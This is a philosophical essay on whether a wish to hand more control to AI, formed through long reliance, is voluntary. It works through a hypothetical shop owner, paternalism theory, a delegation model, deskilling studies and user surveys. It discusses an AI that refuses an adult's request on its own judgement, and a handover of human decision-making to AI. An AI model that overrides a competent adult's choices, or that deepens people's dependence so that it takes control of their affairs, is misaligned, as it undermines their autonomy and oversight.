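# Adaptive Preferences from Reliance on AI: Is the Wish to Hand Over More Control Voluntary?

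## The question and the terms it needs

An adaptive preference is one shaped by a person's options, or her lack of them, in a way that may make it a poor guide to what she values or what is good for her. Much of the writing on the subject is about poverty and oppression. The usual worry there, according to Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, is that deprived people get used to their circumstances and report more contentment than those circumstances warrant. Long use of artificial intelligence may have a similar effect on people who are not deprived. A person who has let an AI do part of her work for years can lose the skill and some of the confidence to do it herself, and may then want to hand over more. The questions are whether that wish is voluntary and how an AI should respond to it.

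### Dana's request

Dana is a hypothetical shop owner with six staff. For two years, an AI has done her budgets, supplier negotiations and letters to staff. She now asks it to make every decision, in the business and at home, with no approval step and no way for her to take the decisions back later. She is an adult, and she is calm and sure about the request.

Dana is what AI developers call the AI's principal, the person whose instructions it acts on. Developers often use the word more broadly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts itself as a principal in its announcement of Claude's new constitution, along with the operators who build products on its models and the people who use them. Here the principal is an individual deciding about her own affairs.

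Dana has relied on the AI for two years. Reliance means regularly using an AI for tasks or decisions one would otherwise do oneself. There is nothing wrong with this in itself, and many shop owners rely on a bookkeeper in the same way. But reliance can lead to deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided because one has stopped practising it. Dana, for example, may no longer be able to tell a supplier's opening bluff from his real price.

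Even that may not matter much. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. On their account, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. They take a similar view of deference, since children properly defer to parents and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority. It is hard to say which kind of skill Dana has lost. Adding up a month's takings seems like navigating by the stars, whereas deciding whether to keep employing a loyal but slow assistant draws on what Dana cares about, and she may get worse at knowing what that is if she never has to make the decision.

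Dana's new request goes beyond reliance to surrendering control, which means giving the AI authority to decide, not just asking it to help with a task. People often do this with one another. An investor lets a fund manager trade without asking her, but the arrangement is reversible because she can move her money if she dislikes the results. Dana's surrender would be irreversible. She might sign over the accounts and instruct the AI to ignore her if she ever changes her mind.

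The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a reason for treating irreversible surrender differently. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that the thing chosen is desirable to him, or at least endurable, so others should usually let him have it. He makes an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. After the sale, the man's staying is no longer evidence of what he wants, because he is not free to leave. If Dana can cancel her arrangement, each month she leaves it in place is some evidence that it suits her, though perhaps weak evidence, since growing reliance may be what stops her from cancelling. If she cannot cancel, the only evidence is from the day she asked for the arrangement. The comparison with slavery is limited, because Dana would keep her shop's profits and the AI would be working for her benefit.

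### The fox and the bridge

The term "adaptive preference" comes from Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016; first published 1983), which takes its title from a fable. A fox cannot reach some ripe grapes on a high vine, so he decides that they are sour. He no longer wants them, but only because he cannot have them.

Elster, a social theorist, wanted to show a problem with utilitarianism, the view that judges social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox does not want the grapes, a utilitarian can keep them from him and count no loss. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would never get them, so it seems perverse to use his indifference to justify keeping them from him. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, describes the process as the unconscious altering of our preferences in light of the options we have. Dana resembles the fox only in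 part. She gave up her decisions herself, a few at a time, rather than having them put out of reach. She also came to want more of what she already has, whereas the fox lost interest in something he lacked.

A preference can be adaptive and still be reasonable. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many of the preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who grows fond of the only town she can afford to live in has made no obvious mistake. Theories differ on what makes an adaptive preference suspect. Elster looks at how the person came to have it, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks at what the person gives up. Robeyns warns that observers who look for adaptive preferences tend to find them where there are none, for instance by misreading a trade-off that someone has made between different parts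 of her life. This warning applies to Dana, who may have decided that she would rather have her evenings free than keep her authority.

Voluntariness is separate from adaptation. A choice is voluntary to the degree that it is the person's own, meaning informed, competent, unforced and not otherwise distorted. A choice can therefore be voluntary enough for one purpose but not for another. Dana's calm is a fair sign that she is competent, but not that she knows how much she has forgotten or has imagined wanting a decision back in five years and being unable to get it.

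Voluntariness matters because of its role in arguments about paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) proposes three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it does so without her consent, and the person who interferes does so only because he believes it will promote her good. Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest, and it is hard to apply to an AI's refusal. If the AI turns Dana down, it declines to do something for her without locking her in or lying to her, and whether that interferes with her liberty is open to dispute.

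The standard example is again Mill's. A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill holds that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If harm is only a danger and not a certainty, Mill holds that the man alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but may not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect fully.

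Dworkin varies the story to separate two positions. Suppose the man speaks only Japanese and no bystander can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous. If he knows and means to die, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. Both terms can apply to individuals and AI systems as well as to states. Soft paternalism is interfering with a person for her own good only when her choice is not voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism is interfering for her own good even though her choice is voluntary. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, draws the line at whether the person chose in a "substantially voluntary way", and the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made that the central question about any interference with an adult's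 choices.

In Mill's terms, Dana faces a danger of harm rather than a certainty, so he would have the AI warn her and then leave the choice to her, unless long reliance counts as one of the states of mind he makes an exception for. It is clearly not delirium, but it is much harder to say whether it could be a kind of absorption that a person does not notice because it feels like ordinary life.

### The dilemma

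The AI's own past work may have helped to produce Dana's wish to hand over more control. Two years ago she might well have refused the same arrangement, and what has changed since could be mostly that she relies on the AI more and has had less practice. If the AI still takes her wish at face value, because the affairs are hers and she has said what she wants, then earlier reliance can justify handing over any amount of control later. Each handover leaves Dana a little less able to manage her affairs, which makes her want the next one, and the AI needs no permission beyond her wanting it. A company that hoped to run its customers' lives could then do so without deceiving or forcing any of them, just by being useful for long enough.

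If the AI discounts the wish, it appears to overrule a competent adult about her own shop and her own kitchen because of a theory about how she came to have that wish. The theory could be used to discount almost anyone's preferences, since nearly all of them were shaped partly by the options the person happened to have. The AI is also badly placed to apply the theory, because it took part in the reliance it would be judging. Discounting the wish is hard to reconcile with what developers say they are building. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to treat users like "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

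Dana can ask again next month or go to another company's system if the AI wrongly refuses her request, but she can't undo the mistake if it wrongly agrees, because she asked for an arrangement she couldn't reverse. This gives some reason for caution about the irreversible part of her request, though it doesn't settle whether an AI may refuse that part when the choice really is hers.

### The dispute of November 2026

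In late November 2026, AI companies publicly disagreed over a much larger version of Dana's question. Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability. In the argument she attributes to them, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, or not at all. By the same reasoning, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, insisting on keeping control is irrational, and perhaps wrong. Mills quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that "life-critical" cases should be turned over to AI, though he has also said that people will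 want to stay in charge of many things even where they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both objected publicly to a handover, without naming Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report, Castro (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He accused Axios of blurring the distinction between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. He opposes the first, writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..." Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that his view of the second is more mixed. He thinks it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug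 or write software unaided, but would slow or stop some uses, for example to limit the disruption of jobs. Axios stood by its story. The argument was still going on 1 December, when Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned in TIME that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

Amodei's distinction is useful, and Dana's request falls on both sides of it. Drawing up a budget and haggling over the price of flour are tasks. But an AI that makes every decision in a household, and that nobody in the household can dismiss, comes close to governing it, even if each decision is mundane.

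A remark by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, comes closer still to the fox. In an October lecture at Harvard, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball said the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will displace humans as the force that drives society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. So far that is resignation, and resigned people still know what they would have preferred. It would become an adaptive preference if they came to welcome the handover because they saw no way to avoid it.

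Questions about whole societies involve voting, legitimacy and the claims of people who never agreed to anything. These issues don't arise when one person decides about her own affairs, but Dana's decision also affects other people. Her six staff have a stake in who sets their hours, as does anyone who lives with her. Mill held that a person answers to society for conduct that harms others, but not for conduct that concerns only herself. An AI that refused Dana for other people's sake would not be acting paternalistically. We will therefore assume that they would fare as well under the AI's decisions as under hers, so Dana's own good is the only ground for refusing her.

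## How reliance on AI weakens skill and invites more reliance

The dilemma about Dana's request depended on two separate assumptions: that each handover leaves her less able to manage her affairs, and that being less able makes her want to hand over more. Researchers have tested the first in randomised experiments, though mostly on people learning something new. Support for the second comes largely from a mathematical model and from what professionals report about themselves.

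Two years ago Dana phoned the flour merchant herself to negotiate prices. Then she let the AI handle a few of the calls, and it got slightly better prices, so she gave it a few more. With less practice, she became worse at judging how far a supplier would lower the price. When she next compared her own results with the AI's, the gap had widened, and she handed over more calls. None of these decisions was an obvious mistake, because each time the AI did get her cheaper flour. The gap would also have widened if her skill had stayed the same and the AI had improved, so her growing reliance doesn't by itself prove that she has lost any skill.

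Dana can lose confidence as well as skill. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) distinguish cognitive deskilling, in which a person gets worse at judging for herself, from metacognitive deskilling, in which she trusts her own judgement less. They cite research in which doctors became less confident in their diagnoses after relying on AI systems, and auditors who had worked mainly with audit software did worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. They argue that the two losses compound, because people who know less and doubt themselves more are slower to overrule the AI when it is wrong. Lost confidence alone could also lead Dana to rely on AI more, if she hands over decisions that she could still make well.

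### A model of the loop

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turned this loop into a pair of equations. They imagine a person who faces a long series of similar tasks, does some herself and delegates the rest to an AI. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The share of tasks she delegates, p, also runs from 0 to 1. The AI has a skill of its own, θₐ, on the same scale as hers. The rates at which her skill and her delegation change over time are dθ/dt and dp/dt:

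$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\,\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,(L - L_a)\,p(1-p)$$

In the first equation, practice builds skill and disuse erodes it. The practice term, (1−p)(1−θ), multiplies the share of tasks she does herself by her room for improvement, because in this model people learn from their errors and beginners make more of them. The disuse term, Δpθ, multiplies the share she delegates by her current skill, and Δ sets how strongly disuse erodes skill relative to how strongly practice builds it. The factor in front, θ(1−θ), keeps skill between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor for mathematical convenience and do not present it as a finding about how people learn.

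The second equation describes how she adjusts her reliance. Her average loss on a task, L = (1−θ)², measures how far she falls short of perfect performance. The AI's loss is Lₐ = (1−θₐ)². She delegates more when her loss is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller. κ sets how quickly she adjusts, and the factor p(1−p) keeps the share between 0 and 1. She follows whichever way of working has been giving better results, without looking ahead.

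Huang and Vishnoi prove that such a person almost always ends up in one of two stable states. Either she has full skill and delegates nothing, or she delegates everything and her skill has fallen to zero, where "zero" stands for whatever ability she would keep without any practice. A small disturbance doesn't dislodge her from either state.

A saddle lies between the two ends, at the point where her skill equals the AI's and her delegation equals (1−θₐ)/(1−θₐ+Δθₐ). Both rates of change are zero there, but almost any nudge sends her towards one end or the other. A boundary curve through the saddle sets a delegation threshold for each level of skill. Someone who delegates more than her threshold slides to the low end, and someone who delegates less climbs to the high end. The threshold rises with skill, so a beginner can cross it with modest reliance, but an expert can cross it too if she delegates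 heavily enough.

### Ruth and Leo

By default, Huang and Vishnoi set AI skill to 0.5, adjustment speed κ to 3 and decay strength Δ to 2. These values put the saddle at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.5/(0.5+1), or one third. Suppose Ruth and Leo both start with a skill of 0.4, a little below the AI's. Ruth delegates 10% of her tasks and Leo 30%.

At the start, Ruth's practice term is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and her disuse term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08. The difference, 0.46, times the factor 0.4 × 0.6, gives a gain in skill of about 0.11 per unit of time. For Leo the terms are 0.42 and 0.24, and his gain is only about 0.04. The AI is still better than either of them, so both begin to delegate more, Ruth at a rate of 0.03 and Leo at 0.07. Following the equations forward from there gives these values:

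| Time | Ruth's skill | Ruth delegates | Leo's skill | Leo delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 11% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.35 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.86 | under 1% | 0.11 | over 99% |
| 20 | 0.94 | under 1% | 0.04 | over 99% |

Ruth's skill passes the AI's shortly after time 1. Her own work then compares well with the AI's, so she delegates less. Leo improves at first too, but his skill peaks at about 0.43, short of the AI's 0.5, so he never sees a reason to delegate less. As he delegates more, he practices less, and from about time 2 his skill declines. For someone with a skill of 0.4, the threshold is about 24% delegation. Ruth started below it and Leo above it.

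In the model, Ruth and Leo diverge because they adjust their reliance to recent results, not because delegating 30% of one's work is too much. If Leo had held his delegation at 30% whatever the results, his skill would have settled at 0.7/(0.7+0.6), or about 0.54, which is well short of Ruth's but better than where he started and slightly better than the AI. For any fixed level of delegation, there is only one stable outcome, and it doesn't depend on where a person starts.

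A better AI makes the low-skill outcome easier to reach. In the model, a person delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her, so raising the AI's skill widens the range over which her reliance grows and makes it grow faster throughout that range. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 11%. Ruth, starting as before, now ends up where Leo did. Her skill peaks at about 0.51, which would have been enough to beat the weaker AI, and then declines. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that as the AI's skill rises, the threshold falls or stays the same at every level of human skill, and that for any starting point, a good enough AI will lead the person to the low-skill outcome. A better AI can also prolong the period in which delegating improves her results, which gives her less reason to suspect a problem.

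### How far to trust the model

Ruth's good outcome depends on her being able to outperform the AI with practice. The model guarantees that she can, because a person working alone always approaches perfect performance and the AI always falls somewhat short of it. That assumption is already false for adding up a month's takings. As the AI's skill approaches 1, the low-skill region spreads to cover nearly every starting point, but what is lost there also changes. In the model, delegation worsens long-run results only because the person would eventually have overtaken the AI by working alone. If Dana could never have matched the AI at pricing, she loses no profit by leaving the pricing to it. She may still lose the ability to tell whether the AI is pricing the way she would want, which the equations don't account for.

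Huang and Vishnoi use illustrative numbers and do not claim that their model is calibrated to human behaviour. Its unit of time could be a week or a year. They use invented data to show how its parameters could be estimated, and they describe results that would count against it, such as finding that early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who began equally skilled. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which presents a rival model of dependence on AI, uses real data. It sets its forgetting rate to match declines in four fields, including school mathematics, colonoscopy and aviation, and the rates differ by a factor of about 25. Because the rates were chosen to reproduce the declines, the match does not confirm the model, but the spread suggests that no single rate would fit budgets, negotiations and letters to staff.

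Huang and Vishnoi found the same two end states when they tried noisy feedback, several skills at once, and an AI whose usefulness depends on the user's ability. If a person also learns by studying the AI's output, the skill level in the low-skill state rises. With learning from the AI half as strong as decay and the other defaults unchanged, someone who delegates everything would keep a skill of about 0.17 instead of zero. If the person overrates the AI, the low-skill region grows.

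For Dana's case, the model's most important limit is that p measures only how much Leo tends to delegate. It doesn't measure whether he likes delegating, regrets it or would defend it to a friend. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that researchers could measure p by asking people how willing they are to delegate before each batch of tasks, but willingness to hand over the next batch is much weaker than a considered wish to be relieved of all of them. A person might delegate everything and resent it. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) predict that the resentment eventually disappears and people experience their dependence as a preference, which the paper calls preference inversion. That is a further psychological claim that doesn't follow from the equations. The model also doesn't cover surrendering control, since even at his lowest level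 of skill Leo can still take back a task tomorrow, though he would do it badly.

### Experiments on people learning with AI

Some of the best evidence that relying on AI weakens skill comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

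Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that result. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The AI group may therefore have kept people whom the control group lost. In the second experiment, with 667 participants, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was. Much of the first gap may well have come from the flaw, and the second experiment's drop of about six percentage points after a session of about 15 minutes is the better estimate.

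The loss was concentrated among people who used the AI to get answers, who made up 61% of the AI group in the second experiment. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had scored similarly beforehand. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials in the wider literature usually randomise which interface people get, not how much of the thinking they hand over.

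Other trials found similar effects. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to an AI mathematics tutor. According to the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), these students' practice grades rose by 48%, but their exam results without the tutor were 17% lower than those of students who never had it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers did less harm. *The enrichment paradox* reports that this version eliminated the decline, while Liu and colleagues say it partly reduced the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise found that people who received feedback prompting them to think about their use of AI later scored close to a group that had worked without it.

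Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 working programmers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with a programming library none of them had used before, and let half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged about 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished a couple of minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. How people used the AI mattered here too. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Each half of the trial had only 26 people, so comparisons between smaller groups are tentative.

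The people in all these trials were learning or practicing a skill in the same session that the researchers tested, so using the AI mostly meant missing that day's practice. Dana, by contrast, could already negotiate, but may have lost the ability after two years of not doing it. The trials apply more directly to a younger shop owner who opens her business with an AI already running it and never learns to negotiate. She could end up wanting the same arrangement as Dana without having lost a skill.

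The trials also leave largely untested whether weaker skill leads to more reliance, since they measure skill and not how much people choose to delegate afterwards. One experiment suggests that overconfidence could limit delegation. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with an AI assistant did better at a board game, averaging 27 of 64 discs against 22 for people without one. When they then played without help, they had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success more highly than the unassisted players rated theirs. Someone who overrates her unaided ability in this way would be slow to notice a loss of skill and, by Huang and Vishnoi's rule, would delegate less than her real skill warrants.

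This is hard to reconcile with the fall in the doctors' confidence. The length of use may explain the difference, since the game lasted a single session, whereas the doctors had relied on their systems at work. People may at first take credit for the AI's success and only later begin to attribute their own successes to the AI. No study described here followed the same people long enough to show this.

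### Experienced doctors

Colonoscopy is the closest parallel to Dana's case, because the doctors who perform it had the skill before they started using AI. They search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined past records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without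 AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a plausible range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Dana's two years look serious if veterans can lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months, but the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see many more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the drop, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections and stresses that two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly.

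Another figure in the study gives reason for doubt. In the later period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. A simpler possibility is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI.

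A larger study has since not found the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was also not significant after adjustment. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups.

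Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might then be a temporary slackening that ends when doctors stop using AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on the AI, so losing it had little effect on them. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

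The rest of the clinical evidence is thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners who had trained with AI later did better independent work, but it studied only six doctors. The present evidence does not justify telling an experienced professional that a few months of AI assistance has made her worse at her job.

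### Disuse and relearning

Dana's case is more extreme than that of the Polish doctors, because she has stopped negotiating altogether, while they kept performing colonoscopies, many of them without help. Older research on disuse is more relevant to her case, and less reassuring. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which people's performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without using a skill, enough to take an average performer down to roughly the bottom tenth. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones, with estimated half-lives of about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical skills. The paper also reports that airline pilots' skill at flying by hand is much more closely related to their recent practice than to their total experience, so Dana's years of haggling before she used AI may protect her less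 than she supposes.

People relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. Psychologists have known this since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s, and Margondai and colleagues accept that it should hold for skills that people lose by relying on AI. They worry that people will need a skill before they have had time to relearn it. A pilot whose autopilot fails, for example, needs to fly well at that moment and can't spend a few weeks recovering her skill first.

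Most of what Dana does is less urgent than that. If her AI failed and she spent a month relearning how to bargain, she would overpay for flour for a month. In most of her affairs, then, it seems she could recover from losing the skill, provided that she keeps the authority to take tasks back. The arrangement she has asked for would remove that authority, leaving her no real negotiations to practise on and no use for the skill if she regained it.

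## What people who rely on AI say and do about giving it up

Dana could probably relearn how to negotiate if she kept the authority to take the work back, but tests of skill can't show whether she would want to. Researchers have learned something about such wants by observing what people refuse to do without AI, taking it away from them for a while, and asking them.

### Developers who held back their tasks

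METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some programmers were unwilling to work without AI when it studied how the tools affected their speed. In early 2025 it had found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. That August it began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another said that doing too much the old way was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

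That sounds like dependence, and the developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most must once have worked without these tools. But METR thinks they held tasks back mainly because they expected AI to save them more time than before, and partly because METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50.

The lower pay rate alone could have led developers to hold some tasks back. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer who submits such a task has an even chance of having to do it without AI. At $50 an hour, she will spend 11 hours on it on average and earn $550. If she keeps it out of the experiment, she will spend 2 hours on it with AI and earn nothing. Submitting the task therefore pays $550 for nine extra hours, or about $61 an hour. At the old rate of $150, it would have paid about $183 for each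 extra hour. A developer who values her time at $100 an hour would have submitted the task at the old rate and held it back at the new one, even if she did not depend on AI.

The calculation assumes that the developer's estimate of 2 hours with AI against 20 without is right, but METR warns that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. Among the ten developers who returned from the first experiment, tasks took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Still, some of them may be refusing to work without AI because they overestimate how much time it saves.

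Pay and expected savings also don't fully explain the Uber remark, which describes work without AI as having become harder to bear. The developers may have lost some of their unaided skill, or they may have kept it and lost patience with working that way. METR didn't test whether their unaided skills had declined, so its results can't separate the two explanations. In either case, the developers wanted to keep a tool that they directed themselves, which is some way short of what Dana requested.

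### What heavy users say

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users of chatbots in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Several compared the experience to doing without a car, a dishwasher or Google. Some put off tasks until the study was over. One undergraduate said that she had never done her coding work without ChatGPT, didn't think she could, and didn't "really have the will to learn it either", since ChatGPT helped her so well. An English teacher described her growing reliance as a slow loss of initiative. She said that when you are standing you want to sit, when sitting you want to lie down, and when lying down you want to sleep. Each handover likewise made the next one more attractive to Dana, but the teacher was complaining about the change.

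The four days also gave some participants a reason to take work back, because they felt that what they produced was more their own and they understood it better. A graduate student in computer science used the break to work out which skills she needed. She reasoned that learning to write code entirely by herself wasn't worth the effort, because she was a researcher and not a developer. Neither she nor the undergraduate intends to learn, but the graduate student had tried going without AI and had thought about what her profession required, whereas the undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due that week. Other participants felt that they had little choice, because everyone around them used chatbots and anyone who didn't would fall behind. That gives them a reason to keep using AI whether or not they like it.

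A study of ten people chosen for their heavy use can't show how common any of this is. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent on AI. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Some handed over decisions as small as where to eat, and others did so with decisions about work and health. One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. The dependent group was also more enthusiastic about AI and more interested in using it in daily life and at work. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether the dependence or the enthusiasm came first.

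Many of the 74 regretted what had happened to them. A programmer noticed their coding skills starting to atrophy. Another participant admitted turning to chatbots too quickly, knowing it would probably be better to work unaided. These people have not come to see their dependence as harmless. But Milton and colleagues identified the dependent group by asking people whether they felt dependent. Someone who had lost the same abilities and no longer saw this as a loss would probably have said no and been counted among the other 216. Reports from friends and relatives might catch some of these cases. One participant knew a parent who had asked a chatbot to plan the children's daily routine, including their bedtimes, and took this as a sign that the parent was struggling, though the parent might have said it was no different from using a book on child-rearing.

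Ethnographers who studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore heard more favourable reports. Users consistently linked long use of AI to a greater sense of agency, which often mattered more to them than their worries about accuracy. The researchers caution that people who feel more capable may not gain any lasting ability. Both kinds of report can be true of the same person. The AI helps Dana get more done. She gets better prices than she used to, answers her staff sooner and has her evenings free, but she has become less able to do the work without it.

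In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking people how much control they would give up. They showed 289 American adults nine tasks each and asked how much of each task they would want an AI to do, from none to all. The tasks came from a pool of 45 that included booking travel and getting support in emotional distress. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than people who hadn't, even after the researchers adjusted for trust in the AI and general attitudes towards it. This could be because using AI makes people want to delegate more, or because people first try AI on tasks they already wanted to hand over. Those who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted AI to do less, and people were more willing to delegate travel and communication than matters of physical or mental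 health.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or keeps the final say. The written answers support the first half of this better than the second. Of the answers from people open to some automation, about two thirds included a request for help or collaboration, 48% included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, and some included both. In just under 9%, people explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule. The others may have thought it too obvious to mention that they would stay in charge. Nobody in the survey had the option of giving up that right for good, as Dana wants to.

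### Deference in real conversations

What people say in a survey may differ from what they do when they are alone with a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues provide evidence of what people do, from 1.5 million conversations that took place during one week in December 2025. After a first screening, an AI model graded the conversations on several scales from none to severe. Three of the scales are relevant to Dana. They measure reliance, "authority projection" (treating the AI as an authority over oneself), and handing over decisions that depend on one's values.

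| Grade | Reliance | Authority projection | Decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Checks with the AI out of habit | Treats it as the expert on some subjects | Asks for its view on minor matters |
| Moderate | Has difficulty functioning without it | Regularly puts its judgement above one's own | Regularly hands over some significant decisions |
| Severe | Cannot function without it | Submits to it completely | Hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

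Over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Dana's request would count as severe in the last column, but she might score low on reliance because she shows no distress at the thought of doing without the AI.

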